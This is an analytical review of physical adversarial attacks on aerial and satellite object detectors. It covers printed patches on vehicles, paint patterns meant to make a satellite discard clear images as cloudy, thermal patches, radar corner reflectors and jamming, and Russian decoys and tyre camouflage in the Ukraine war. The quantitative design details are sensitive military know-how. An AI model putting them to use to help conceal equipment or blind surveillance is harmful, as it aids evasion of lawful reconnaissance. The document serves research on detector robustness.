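Woo and Lee's new digital results support the earlier ones. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on the same collection of aerial photographs. Against this detector, a patch pasted on the roof lowered the scores of cars in the street by 73 per cent, and strips pasted around the car lowered them by 86 per cent. Random patterns lowered them by 29 and 21 per cent respectively. All four figures are within about five percentage points of the originals. Woo and Lee also tried two strips, one on each side of the car, instead of three. Two strips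 would be easier to lay out, and they still lowered the scores by 67 per cent.

Another of their experiments varied the penalty for sharp colour changes, using strips that they had optimised with simulated weather.

| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2.5 | 79% |
| 5.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 40 | 47% |

Researchers usually add this penalty so that a camera can pick up the printed pattern. In this test nothing was printed, yet the attack was still weakest without the penalty. This is probably because fine detail disappears when the software shrinks each picture for the detector, and the penalty favours broad areas of colour that survive. If so, an attacker on the ground loses little effectiveness by using a pattern coarse enough to paint, unless the penalty is so strong that the pattern becomes a nearly uniform colour.

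### A Jeep in the Mojave

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, tested their patches on a desert property in California. A hired drone pilot filmed 22 sequences of a Jeep Wrangler driving there. The drone flew mostly at 400 feet (122 m) but sometimes descended towards the Jeep. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They printed their main patches on matte paper 1.2 m square and also tried smaller sheets and fabric. Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it.

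They used four versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three had further training on satellite images, photographs from aircraft, or pictures from a low-flying drone. Pasted patches had cut one version's average precision from 0.45 to 0.00, but the printed ones had no effect that the team could see. In the frames they show, the detector still drew a box around the Jeep, although it labeled the vehicle a haul truck, and drew no false boxes on the patch.

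The false boxes matter because these patches, unlike those of Du and colleagues, were optimised to increase the detector's total error. When pasted, they sometimes suppressed detections of real objects nearby, but they mostly produced false boxes on the patch itself, which would not hide the vehicle carrying it. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge this and say they put the patch on the Jeep for convenience, to film it against many backgrounds.

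They then looked for the cause of the failure. The detector drew many false boxes on close-up phone photos of the printed patches and none on a picture of a white wall, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. They also pasted a patch into a frame of the desert footage, where it worked, so the unfamiliar scenery alone did not defeat it. But in a phone picture of the Jeep with several printed patches attached, the detector again drew no false boxes on the patches. These checks cover only a few pictures, but they suggest that the patches failed because they were too small in the image, the light was different, or both.

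### Size in the picture

The patches were designed on a computer to be 160 or 320 pixels wide. The width of the printed patches in the drone footage can be estimated by assuming an 84-degree field of view, which Shrestha and colleagues chose for their simulation to resemble a common drone camera. From 122 m, a frame would span about 220 m of ground. Nearly all the footage is 1,920 pixels wide, so each pixel would cover about 11 cm and the 1.2 m patch would be about 11 pixels wide. The drone would have had to descend to about 8 m for the patch to reach 160 pixels. A phone held close to the paper can easily capture the patch at that width.

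These patches could not work after shrinking from 160 pixels to 11, or 7 per cent of their original width. Shrinking a pasted patch to 89.5 per cent of its width was enough to cancel its effect. That result comes from a single picture and is not a general limit, but 7 per cent is so much smaller that the exact limit hardly matters.

Hartnett and colleagues tried to fix the problem for one patch by randomly varying its size during design, from half to double, but it worked no better in the desert. This is weak evidence against the size explanation, because even the smallest version was about seven times as wide as the patch in the footage. Du and colleagues also varied the size randomly, but around the size the printed patch would have in pictures of the site. Of the differences between the two experiments, this one has the most evidence behind it.

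### Other differences between the two tests

The experiments differed in so many ways that size cannot be the whole comparison.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep |
| Largest roof patch | 1.19 × 0.84 m | 1.22 × 1.22 m |
| Pictures used in the design | Taken at the test sites | Existing satellite, aircraft and drone datasets |
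| Random changes in the design | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise | None for seven patches, size for one |
| Aim of the pattern | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's total error |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Result reported | Average scores | Whether any frame showed the intended effect |

Du and colleagues designed their pattern on pictures of the test site, which probably helped, because it had to work only against those surfaces and from that height. They report no test of the car-park patch on the street, which would have measured how much this helped. The patch that worked when pasted into desert footage was designed on a different set of pictures, so a large pasted patch evidently doesn't require knowledge of the site, though a small printed one may.

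Hartnett and colleagues made almost no use of expectation over transformation, which optimizes a patch over random changes in conditions such as light and angle, and they say that it might have improved their results. Close-up phone pictures suggest that their patches tolerated some change in light and angle. Even so, this omission alone makes the experiment a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do.

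The drone in the desert was two to three times as far from its target as the cameras of Du and colleagues, but flying at their height would not have made the patches work. The patches also failed in frames taken from lower down, and on the estimate above they would still have been only about 22 pixels wide from 60 m.

The detectors used in the desert were weak. The version trained on satellite images had a mean average precision of 0.05 on its test images, which came from a competition whose winner scored 0.28. The best version scored 0.71, but it could detect only Humvees, which are military vehicles larger than the Jeep in the footage. This weakness does not explain why the patches failed, because weak detectors' scores tend to be closer to the threshold, which should normally help the attacker. However, it does make the footage hard to interpret. The Jeep was misidentified as a haul truck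 and, in one close-up, as a building, and with so many errors unrelated to the patch, a modest effect from it could go unnoticed.

**Type of detector.** Digital results suggest that Faster R-CNN is easier to fool than YOLOv3, not harder. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) designed patches to hide aircraft from ten detectors. The table shows average precision for five of them, each facing the patch designed for it. A score of 100 means the detector did as well as on clean pictures.

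| Detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Patch on the aircraft | Patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

Faster R-CNN lost more than YOLOv3, both in total and after subtracting the effect of noise. The newer detectors at the bottom of the table were less affected by a patch on the aircraft. Both field tests therefore used detectors that were comparatively easy to fool, and neither had been trained to resist patches.

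The two studies measured success differently. If a patch lowered a car's score from 0.90 to 0.67, Du and colleagues would report a reduction of about 25 per cent. Hartnett and colleagues, who looked at the boxes on the screen, would report no apparent effect, because the box would still be there. Some of their printed patches may therefore have lowered the Jeep's score without anyone noticing. This difference may make the results look further apart than they are, but it can't explain all of the disagreement, because most of Du and colleagues' patches lowered scores enough to remove the box.

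Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful next step would be to film the Jeep again with a new patch next to a plain sheet of the same size. The patch would be designed to be 11 pixels wide, using footage of the same property and random changes of angle and light. If that patch also failed, the pessimism of Hartnett and colleagues would be much better supported.

The two results are compatible, because a patch can work in the place, at the height and against the detector it was made for, and still fail at a very different size. Hartnett and colleagues also claim that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current models and methods, but their experiment is too narrow to support this, as they partly concede in their list of limitations. Du and colleagues call the threat realistic, which is fair for a drone at 60 m facing an attacker who knows the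 detector.

Neither team compared its patches with ordinary camouflage. A tarpaulin over the grey car might have lowered its detection score more than the printed pattern did, without requiring a copy of the detector.

### Toy cars and model aircraft

A photograph does not record absolute size, so researchers can imitate a view from the air with small models. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ from a camera with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, has a length in the image of

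$$L_{px} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

Dividing both $L$ and $d$ by 24 leaves the result unchanged. A 1/24-scale toy car photographed from 2.5 m covers as many pixels as a real car photographed from 60 m. If the patch shrinks with the car, each pixel also covers the same number of pattern cells. But the toy has different paint and reflections, there is almost no air between it and the camera, and the camera doesn't move.

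Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal this way on two die-cast vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from the same position, seconds apart, so that light and exposure would match. They took 24 pairs of photos, indoors and on a driveway, under three kinds of light. They had planned to use a printed frame of markers to calculate the camera's distance, but they assembled it incorrectly, so they used the known length of the vehicles instead. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height fell within the 19 to 63 m range of their simulation.

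The RetinaNet detector found the vehicle in all 21 clean pictures, and the decal did not hide it in any of the others. With no successes in $n$ trials, the highest success rate compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 trials, the upper limit is 13.3 per cent, just above the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent for near-vertical views. If the printed decal worked at that simulated rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about one time in fifteen. Shrestha and colleagues therefore do not claim that printing weakened the decal, and estimate that they would need around 100 pairs to distinguish a rate of 12.1 per cent from zero.

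Even the 13.3 per cent limit is probably too low. The formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they show only seven different poses, and pictures of the same pose tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each pose once raises the limit to about 35 per cent.

The decal's only success came from outside the altitude range, in one of three pairs of pictures taken with the camera too close, equivalent to flying below 19 m. The detector found the vehicle in two of the three clean pictures, and in one of those two pairs the decal lowered the detection score from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues left this pair out of the calculation because of the height. The result is consistent with the simulation, in which the decal worked best from low altitude against a network that labels every pixel, but one pair is not enough to establish a trend.

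The printed test also produced no usable result for the segmentation networks, on which the decal had done best in simulation. SegFormer-B0 outlined the toy vehicles well enough to be worth attacking in only 5 of the 24 clean pictures. The decal also lay on the cargo bed of a toy pickup, although it had been designed for a roof. Shrestha and colleagues state that the test provides no evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

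Lian and colleagues ran two kinds of physical test in their 2022 study, neither with a real aircraft. In the first, they photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in an image from a public dataset. The detector's confidence fell by as much as 1.00, the full scale. This test includes the colour changes from printing and photography, but the patch and the aircraft were not photographed in the same light. In the second, they photographed model aircraft with patches from several distances and angles. They report that the attack worked on most targets and show examples, but they give no overall success rate, so the result is hard to compare with those of the other studies.

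The researchers used patches of only 50 by 50 cells because they expected simple patterns to lose less in printing and photography. This choice also suits overhead images. In digital tests, the coarse patches usually did about as well as patches of 150 by 150 cells, and they did better against several detectors.

In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the pattern on the ground beneath the aircraft, leaving the aircraft bare. They photographed a model aircraft against black, used software to find its outline, and optimized only the pixels outside it, which produced a square mat with an aircraft-shaped gap. To design the pattern, they pasted pictures of the mat and model beside the aircraft in aerial photographs, then adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's scores for both the model and the aircraft already in the photographs. The physical tests again used scale models. In one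 example, the detector misses the aircraft on the patterned ground but finds the ones next to them.

This design avoids the need for a patch on the aircraft itself, which would be small and may interfere with flying. The mat is about as large as the aircraft, so a mat for a 30 m aircraft would be roughly 100 pixels across in a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel. The air force would have to paint the pattern on the apron and park the aircraft over the gap every time, facing the right way. The printed strips of Du and colleagues lost about half their effect outdoors, possibly because of small placement errors, and a full-size mat could have the same weakness. A tabletop test with a model does not show how accurately a ground crew would have to park.

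The *ColorFD* test recoloured aircraft in stored pictures, so it is no evidence of how real paint on a full-size aircraft would perform.

### From drones to satellites

No satellite photographed any of the printed patches in these studies. Du and colleagues write that their results indicate a palpable threat to the processing of satellite imagery, but their cameras were only 40 and 60 m above the ground. At 30 cm per pixel, their roof patch would cover only about 4 by 3 pixels, and their weather simulations do not reproduce this loss of resolution.

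The desert test also doesn't show how a detector trained on satellite images would react to a larger pattern seen from orbit. It included one such detector, which did not react to a printed patch, but the team ran it on drone footage, in which a Jeep appears several times larger than in satellite images.

A team could run such a test without access to a satellite operator's systems. It could paint or lay out a pattern 10 m or more across, put a plain area of the same size beside a similar object, and order commercial images of both on several dates. Without such a test, the case that printed patterns would work against satellites rests on geometry and simulation, while the positive evidence from full-size vehicles comes from three cars filmed at close range.

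## Attacks on multispectral, thermal and radar sensors

The attacks described so far target pictures taken in visible light. Satellites and drones also carry sensors that record near-infrared light, heat or radar echoes, and a printed sheet that is vivid in visible light may appear almost uniform in the data from these sensors. Which patterns an attacker on the ground can use therefore depends on the sensor.

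### Paint that a satellite mistakes for cloud

A multispectral sensor records several bands of light (13 on Sentinel-2), some of them invisible to people. Cloud covers about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, so some satellites check for cloud on board and transmit only the clear pictures. The European satellite PhiSat-1 did this with a small neural network, CloudScout. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues tried to make the network label a clear scene as cloudy, so that the satellite would discard the picture. A successful attack hides everything in the scene, and analysts can't notice it because they never receive the picture.

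The attack targeted a copy of CloudScout rebuilt from its published description and trained on Sentinel-2 data, so the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The network gives one label to each scene, which is about 10 km wide with 20 m pixels. It uses only three bands: a very short-wave blue, ordinary blue and near infrared.

The attacker cannot choose a pattern's brightness in each band freely, because a coating that is bright in one band has a fixed brightness in the others. Du and colleagues measured 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer and required every pixel $p$ of the pattern to be a weighted average of them:

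$$p = Cw, \qquad w_q \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{q=1}^{80} w_q = 1$$

where $C$ lists the brightness of each paint in each of the 13 bands and $w_q$ is the share of paint $q$. Mixing paints in a bucket does not average their colours so neatly. But an attacker could paint parts of each 20 m square in different colours, and the sensor would then do the averaging.

The computer adjusted the shares to minimise

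$$L = \Psi + \alpha\,\Phi + \beta\,\Omega$$

Here $\Psi$ falls as the network's confidence that cloud is present rises, $\Phi$ measures how far each mixture is from a single real paint, and $\Omega$ measures how much the visible colours differ from those of the surrounding land. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 5 and 0.05. Du and colleagues then pasted one finished pattern, 100 pixels square, into 400 clear scenes not used to design it.

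| Limits on the pattern | Clear scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 100% |
| Any brightness in any band | 3% |
| Mixtures of the measured paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to single paints | 19% |
| Close to single paints, in the colours of hills | 28% |
| Close to single paints, in the colours of a desert | 37% |

Even the most restricted pattern would have made the satellite discard 63 per cent of the clear scenes. Camouflage doesn't weaken the attack much because only one of the network's three bands, blue, is among the three that determine how the ground looks to a person. But the comparison doesn't include a plain white square of the same size as a control. Clouds are white, so such a square might also have fooled the network fairly often.

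The pattern would cover 4 square kilometres of ground. Splitting the same area into four squares made the attack much weaker, and the network still labelled 62 per cent of scenes correctly when the squares were close together and 87 per cent when they were far apart. Du and colleagues never built the pattern, because they could not afford one that size or arrange for a satellite to photograph it when they needed it. They point out that some airports and solar farms are larger. A government could probably afford the paint, but any satellite that transmits all its pictures would still photograph the site.

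Using all 13 bands protected the network much better than enlarging it. The attacker designed a new pattern for each network, but a 13-band version still labelled 96 per cent of the scenes correctly, compared with 38 and 25 per cent for two larger three-band networks. Du and colleagues suggest that it is harder to mislead a network in 13 bands at once.

That is plausible, but the paint data may exaggerate the protection. Du and colleagues multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight, but the satellite data they used are already reflectances, with the sunlight divided out. The simulated paints would therefore be too dark in the longer infrared bands, where sunlight is weak, and real white paint might be more easily mistaken for cloud in those bands.

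### Heat, insulation and sunlight

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm. The power that each square metre radiates is

$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, $\sigma$ is a physical constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Most ordinary paints have an emissivity of around 0.9 whatever their colour, while bare polished metal has a very low one. A printed sheet at an even temperature therefore looks nearly blank to a thermal camera. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) makes the same point about attacks that rely on visible texture, which hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce.

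An attacker can instead change how heat reaches the surface. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) describes patches of insulating material that take half an hour to make. In physical tests, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against pedestrian and vehicle detectors. Fine patterns are harder to make with heat than with ink. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that methods that rely on heating or cooling produce blurred edges and drifting temperatures. It proposes a surface whose emissivity changes with an electric signal, so its apparent temperature can change while its real temperature stays the same.

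Some thermal attacks can't be carried out physically. *AirflowAttack* (2026) adds a pattern imitating turbulent air to infrared images taken from above, targeting the models that interpret them. Nobody can arrange real turbulence so precisely, so an attacker would have to alter the image's pixels, much as FogFool does with fake fog.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, did test a thermal attack from overhead, and found a way to make printed colour matter after all. Dark colours absorb more sunlight and get hotter, so a coloured board in the sun also has a pattern of warm and cool areas. They describe the surface temperature as

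$$T_{surface} = \left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma} + T_{ambient}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $G$ is the strength of the sunlight and $\alpha$ is the share that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. In air at 20°C, with sunlight of 800 watts per square metre and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula gives about 110°C for black and 47°C for white. Real boards stay much cooler, because the formula leaves out the heat that the air carries away, but the order is right. At night $G$ is zero and the two colours have the same temperature. The attack should then fade, just when a thermal camera is most useful.

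Long and colleagues designed their patch from measurements rather than the formula. They photographed boards printed with many colours using a visible and an infrared camera together, and trained a small network to predict each colour's infrared brightness. This let them optimise one printed pattern for both cameras. In tests with pasted patches against the YOLOv5 detector, the pattern suppressed 73.8 per cent of detections in infrared images, compared with 20.7 per cent when it was designed without the network.

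For the physical test, they attached foam boards 1.2 m square to car roofs and filmed them from drones carrying both cameras. They report that the patches worked from roughly 10 to 100 m away, but they mostly show examples and don't count the successful frames.

The paper also compares the patch with single-colour boards, which hid cars from the infrared detector 5 to 11 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the patch. The paper labels this a real-world comparison, but the patch's score in visible light, 71.5 per cent, is identical to its digital score on one of the datasets, so it is unclear how much of the comparison comes from real boards. The pictures show that a thermal attack on a full-size vehicle can work when the vehicle is viewed from a drone in daylight, but they don't show how often it works.

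### What a reflector can do to a radar image

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, transmits its own signal, so it works at night and through cloud. As the satellite or aircraft moves, it sends out pulses and records the echoes. An echo from an object at distance $r$ returns after a time

$$\tau = \frac{2r}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. This gives the object's distance, and the way the echo's phase changes during the flight gives its position along the flight path. Software combines the echoes from all these positions as if one very long antenna had received them, and calculates the brightness of every point on the ground.

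Each object contributes to many echoes, and each echo contains reflections from the whole scene. A metal corner therefore appears as a bright peak with a characteristic spread around it, and its brightness depends on the direction of the radar. Someone editing the image can brighten one pixel without changing its neighbours, or add a bright point in a radar shadow, which no pulse reaches, but no object on the ground would produce either effect, however small the change.

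*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) therefore limits the attacker to placing objects near the target and choosing their shape, size, position and orientation. *SAIPAS* is stricter, giving the attacker only a few corner reflectors and no knowledge of the radar's viewing direction. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. Armed forces already use them as decoys. In the simulation, each plate is 30 cm across.

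The images came from MSTAR, an American military collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle from all sides. The target was AConvNet, a network that identified the vehicle correctly in 99.6 per cent of test images. The simulation calculated the echoes from the reflectors, turned them into an image with the same steps that a radar uses, and added the result to the real picture:

$$O(S+\tilde{S}) \approx O(S) + O(\tilde{S})$$

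where $S$ is the original scene, $\tilde{S}$ the reflectors and $O$ the imaging process. With four reflectors the attacker had only 13 numbers to choose, compared with thousands in a typical patch.

A reflector is bright only within about a quarter of a full circle, so at least four are necessary to cover every direction.

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the radar's direction | Images misidentified |
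|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | None | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | None | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | None | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | Exact | up to 99.2% |

The random reflectors were the same size and covered the same directions as the optimised ones, so they are a good control. The 62-percentage-point gap must come from where the optimised reflectors stand and how they tilt. The bottom row overstates the attack's strength because it was measured on the same images used to design the reflectors. It still shows how much stronger an attack appears when a study assumes a known viewing direction, as earlier studies of radar reflectors did.

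The reflector arrangements also worked against some networks they were not designed for. Those optimised on AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9 per cent of images, although MobileNetV2 was consistently harder to fool.

All these figures are for a network that identifies a vehicle already centred in the image. Reflectors add bright points, so they might make the network mistake a tank for a lorry, but they would probably make the tank easier for a detector to find. The simulation also ignores echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector. MSTAR has no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers had to choose a peak brightness for the reflectors, and used half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest points. *SAIPAS* states that nobody has yet carried out a validated flight test of such an attack on radar recognition.

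### Jamming and false echoes

A third kind of attacker interferes with the signal on its way to the sensor. An attacker can do this to a radar with only a transmitter whose signal it can receive, without accessing the stored image or changing the objects in the scene. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, reports that Chinese military exercises regularly include jammers against space-based radars. It also describes a Russian laser, Peresvet, that can mask missile deployments by blinding satellite sensors.

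An attacker can ruin a radar image by jamming the sensor, without knowing anything about neural networks. Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* describes an image from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 in which interference covered the whole city and hid the ships in the harbour. Satellites using a different frequency band seemed unaffected. The jammer may have been aimed at other radars on Sentinel-1's band, or it may have been off when the other satellites passed. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* also questions claims that Russia deliberately jammed Sentinel-1 over Ukraine. An analyst can see that a jammed image is unusable and order another, but a false echo that looks like an ordinary object is harder to notice.

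Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, try to make jamming that subtle. They describe the jammed image as

$$x^{phy} = I(s_r + s_j)$$

where $s_r$ is the echo from the scene, $s_j$ the jammer's signal and $I$ the process that turns signals into an image. Their pattern darkens parts of each ship instead of covering it with noise. In 100 test images it cut the mean average precision of a YOLOv5 detector from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent. The share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false boxes rose from 0.04 to about one per image, which would hardly help someone trying to avoid attention.

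Zhang and colleagues made these changes in stored images without transmitting anything, so they skipped the hardest step, which is aligning the jammer's signal with the ship's echo. To darken the ship, the signal has to cancel part of the echo, so the peaks of one wave must meet the troughs of the other. If the two are equally strong and the timing is off by a sixth of a wave, the ship is as bright as before. At Sentinel-1's wavelength of about 5.5 cm, misjudging the distance to a reflecting surface by 5 mm is enough to cause that error. The study also has no control in which the ships are evenly dimmed, and it placed its own patches on the ships but the patches it compared them with at random. The results are evidence about a pixel-level attack inspired by jamming, but little evidence of what a transmitter could achieve.

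Engineers have built and tested devices that deceive the radar itself. *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Ding, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a metasurface, a panel that can rapidly change the phase of the waves it reflects. In experiments, it created several false moving objects in the output of a radar designed to find moving vehicles. *A Broadband Information Metasurface-Assisted Target Jamming System for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024) describes a panel of 900 switchable units and a flight test with a radar aircraft and a Volkswagen saloon. It reports that the system could disguise the target's echo and produce false copies of it.

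Someone has to install such a panel, so it changes the scene as a physical attack does, but it works by altering the signal. Neither study optimised the false echoes against a neural network. A convincing false echo may not need this optimisation, since a detector that reports it is correct about what the radar image shows. A signature check would not catch the false echo, because the satellite did receive the signal.

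### Attacking two sensors at once

Adding a second sensor should make hiding harder, because the attacker needs one object that fools both. For example, a printed sheet does little to a radar echo, and a metal reflector is visible in a photograph. But the patch made by Long and colleagues shows that visible light and heat are not so independent, at least in sunshine.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, had already attacked both visible and infrared detection with a single patch. They optimised its shape, which shows up in both kinds of image, and report a success rate of over 80 per cent. When Long and colleagues tested this method on drone images with YOLOv5, it succeeded 41.6 per cent of the time, against 66.7 per cent for their own patch. Long and colleagues attribute the lower rate to such shapes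 usually being designed on a single pair of images, so that they work poorly on other vehicles and scenes.

The protection a second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose it raises an alarm when either camera detects a car. In one digital test, the patch of Long and colleagues suppressed 69.2 per cent of YOLOv5's detections in visible light and 73.8 per cent in infrared. If these rates apply to the same cars, the patch hid between 43 and 69 per cent of them from both cameras, depending on how much the failures overlapped. Without the network that predicts infrared brightness, the patch could have hidden at most 20.7 per cent from both. The second camera is therefore a much stronger defence against an attacker who prepared for only one camera than against one who prepared for both.

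A system that reports a car only when both cameras detect it would make cars easier to hide, since the attacker could fool either camera. It would be better at rejecting decoys, which have to look right to both. A defender who worries about both hidden vehicles and decoys therefore needs a different rule for each.

None of these experiments attacked optical and radar images together. Combining the two should leave an attacker fewer options than combining visible and infrared images, because a radar echo depends on shape and material and hardly at all on printed colour. But the two images often come from different satellites, hours apart. If a vehicle is missing from the second image, the defender may have to decide whether it was hidden or had left.

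## Camouflage and decoys observed in war

Soldiers hid equipment from aircraft and built decoys for them to bomb long before anyone used neural networks to search aerial images. Russian forces have done both during the war in Ukraine, using car tyres, ordinary paint and dummy weapons, and some of their recent methods seem meant to fool software. No public evidence shows that anyone designed these patterns against a detector, as researchers design adversarial patches. They are unoptimised, meaning that someone picked a pattern that looked likely to work.

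| Measure | First seen | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Barges with radar reflectors near ports and bridges | 2022 | Disrupt radar images |
| Black paint on the bows and sterns of warships | June 2023 | Make the ship look shorter |
| Aircraft painted on airfields | Summer 2023 | Create a false target |
| Car tyres on bombers | August 2023 | Disputed |
| White stripes on trucks | May 2026 | Hide the truck from drone software |

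### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on top of two Tu-95 strategic bombers at Engels air base, hundreds of kilometres inside Russia (Cotovio and Mezzofiore, *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, CNN). Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. By October 2024, crews at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, were laying up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024), which cites the *Barents Observer*.

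Forty car tyres, each about 65 cm across, cover only about 13 of the 290 square metres of a Tu-95 bomber's wing. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each tyre is about two pixels wide, which is enough for the tyres to show up as a row of dark dots.

Observers disagreed about the purpose of the tyres. One analyst told Cotovio and Mezzofiore that they might stop fragments from an explosion above the aircraft. A drone manufacturer thought they might reduce the aircraft's heat signature, though infrared cameras would still detect it. A NATO official believed they were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would have any effect. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) lists another theory, that the tyres make radar targeting harder, and notes that they altered a Tu-95's appearance in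 radar images.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues instead that the tyres are meant to confuse missiles that use image matching. Some cruise missiles carry an infrared camera and compare its images near the target with a stored library. If tyres break up the aircraft's outline, the match may fail. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which have such a camera, and was reportedly using a version of its own Neptune missile with one. An earlier War Zone article pointed out that crude drones had already attacked Engels repeatedly without any tyres appearing.

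That timing is suggestive, but Ukraine was also sending many more drones at the time. In the last week of August, it attacked six Russian regions in what was then its biggest drone assault of the war, reportedly damaging several transport planes at Pskov. Commanders worried about drones had just as much reason to start using tyres that week.

In the CSIS event transcript *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called a plane with tyres on its wings a classic unclassified example and said that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore did not mention Russia or its reasons in that passage, but many later articles cite the remark as if it settled why Russia put tyres on its planes. The War Zone's headline said the US military had confirmed the purpose, and The Moscow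 Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) attributed the explanation of Russia's intent to Moore.

The remark is still useful evidence about detectors because it suggests that people at Central Command knew of models that failed on such pictures, although Moore gave no figures and did not name the models. It doesn't establish why the crews at Engels laid the tyres. An image-matching missile also works differently from the detectors that researchers attack with patches. It uses infrared to find one expected object from a low and changing angle, so a trick that defeats it may not affect a detector searching satellite images.

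Moore focused on how quickly models can be retrained. If a command needs six months to teach a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. Moore wanted users to label new pictures and retrain the models themselves, and Central Command had chosen five suppliers from about 100 applicants to test tools for this. The host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

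### The drone strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine targeted five Russian air bases, including Olenya, with small drones smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks nearby. The Moscow Times reviewed the footage and found tyres on the wings of aircraft at Olenya. At another base, drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance aircraft, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared the videos with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Four of the destroyed aircraft were Tu-95s at Olenya.

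These losses are a poor test of the tyres because, according to Janes, people probably took control of the drones near the targets. A pilot watching a video feed can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

The security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine had used museum aircraft as training data so that the drones would strike the planes' weak spots. Museum aircraft presumably have no tyres on their wings, so a drone that used a model trained on them to attack a tyre-covered bomber would have tested what Moore described. But the public accounts do not identify which drones software was steering at the end and which aircraft they attacked, so nobody outside the operation can tell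 whether the tyres made any of them miss.

### Painted aircraft and dummy weapons

Painted silhouettes add false aircraft to an image, whereas tyres might hide real ones. In *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, Africk (2024) traced the first silhouettes to Yeysk air base in the summer of 2023. White plane-shaped areas appeared on the ground there and were later painted to look like fighter jets. Silhouettes then appeared at other bases near Ukraine. At Engels and Dyagilevo, which Ukrainian drones had already attacked, the paintings imitate bombers.

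Britain's Ministry of Defence found aircraft silhouettes at nine air bases in March 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024). Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reports that an update in early April mentioned Kirovskoe in Crimea and at least 12 other bases. Some of the increase may come from analysts looking harder.

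The April update also described how the deception failed. Russian helicopters regularly landed on the silhouettes, and a satellite photographed a Ka-52 parked on top of a painted Su-30. Anyone who saw the image could tell that the jet was flat, without needing a sophisticated detector.

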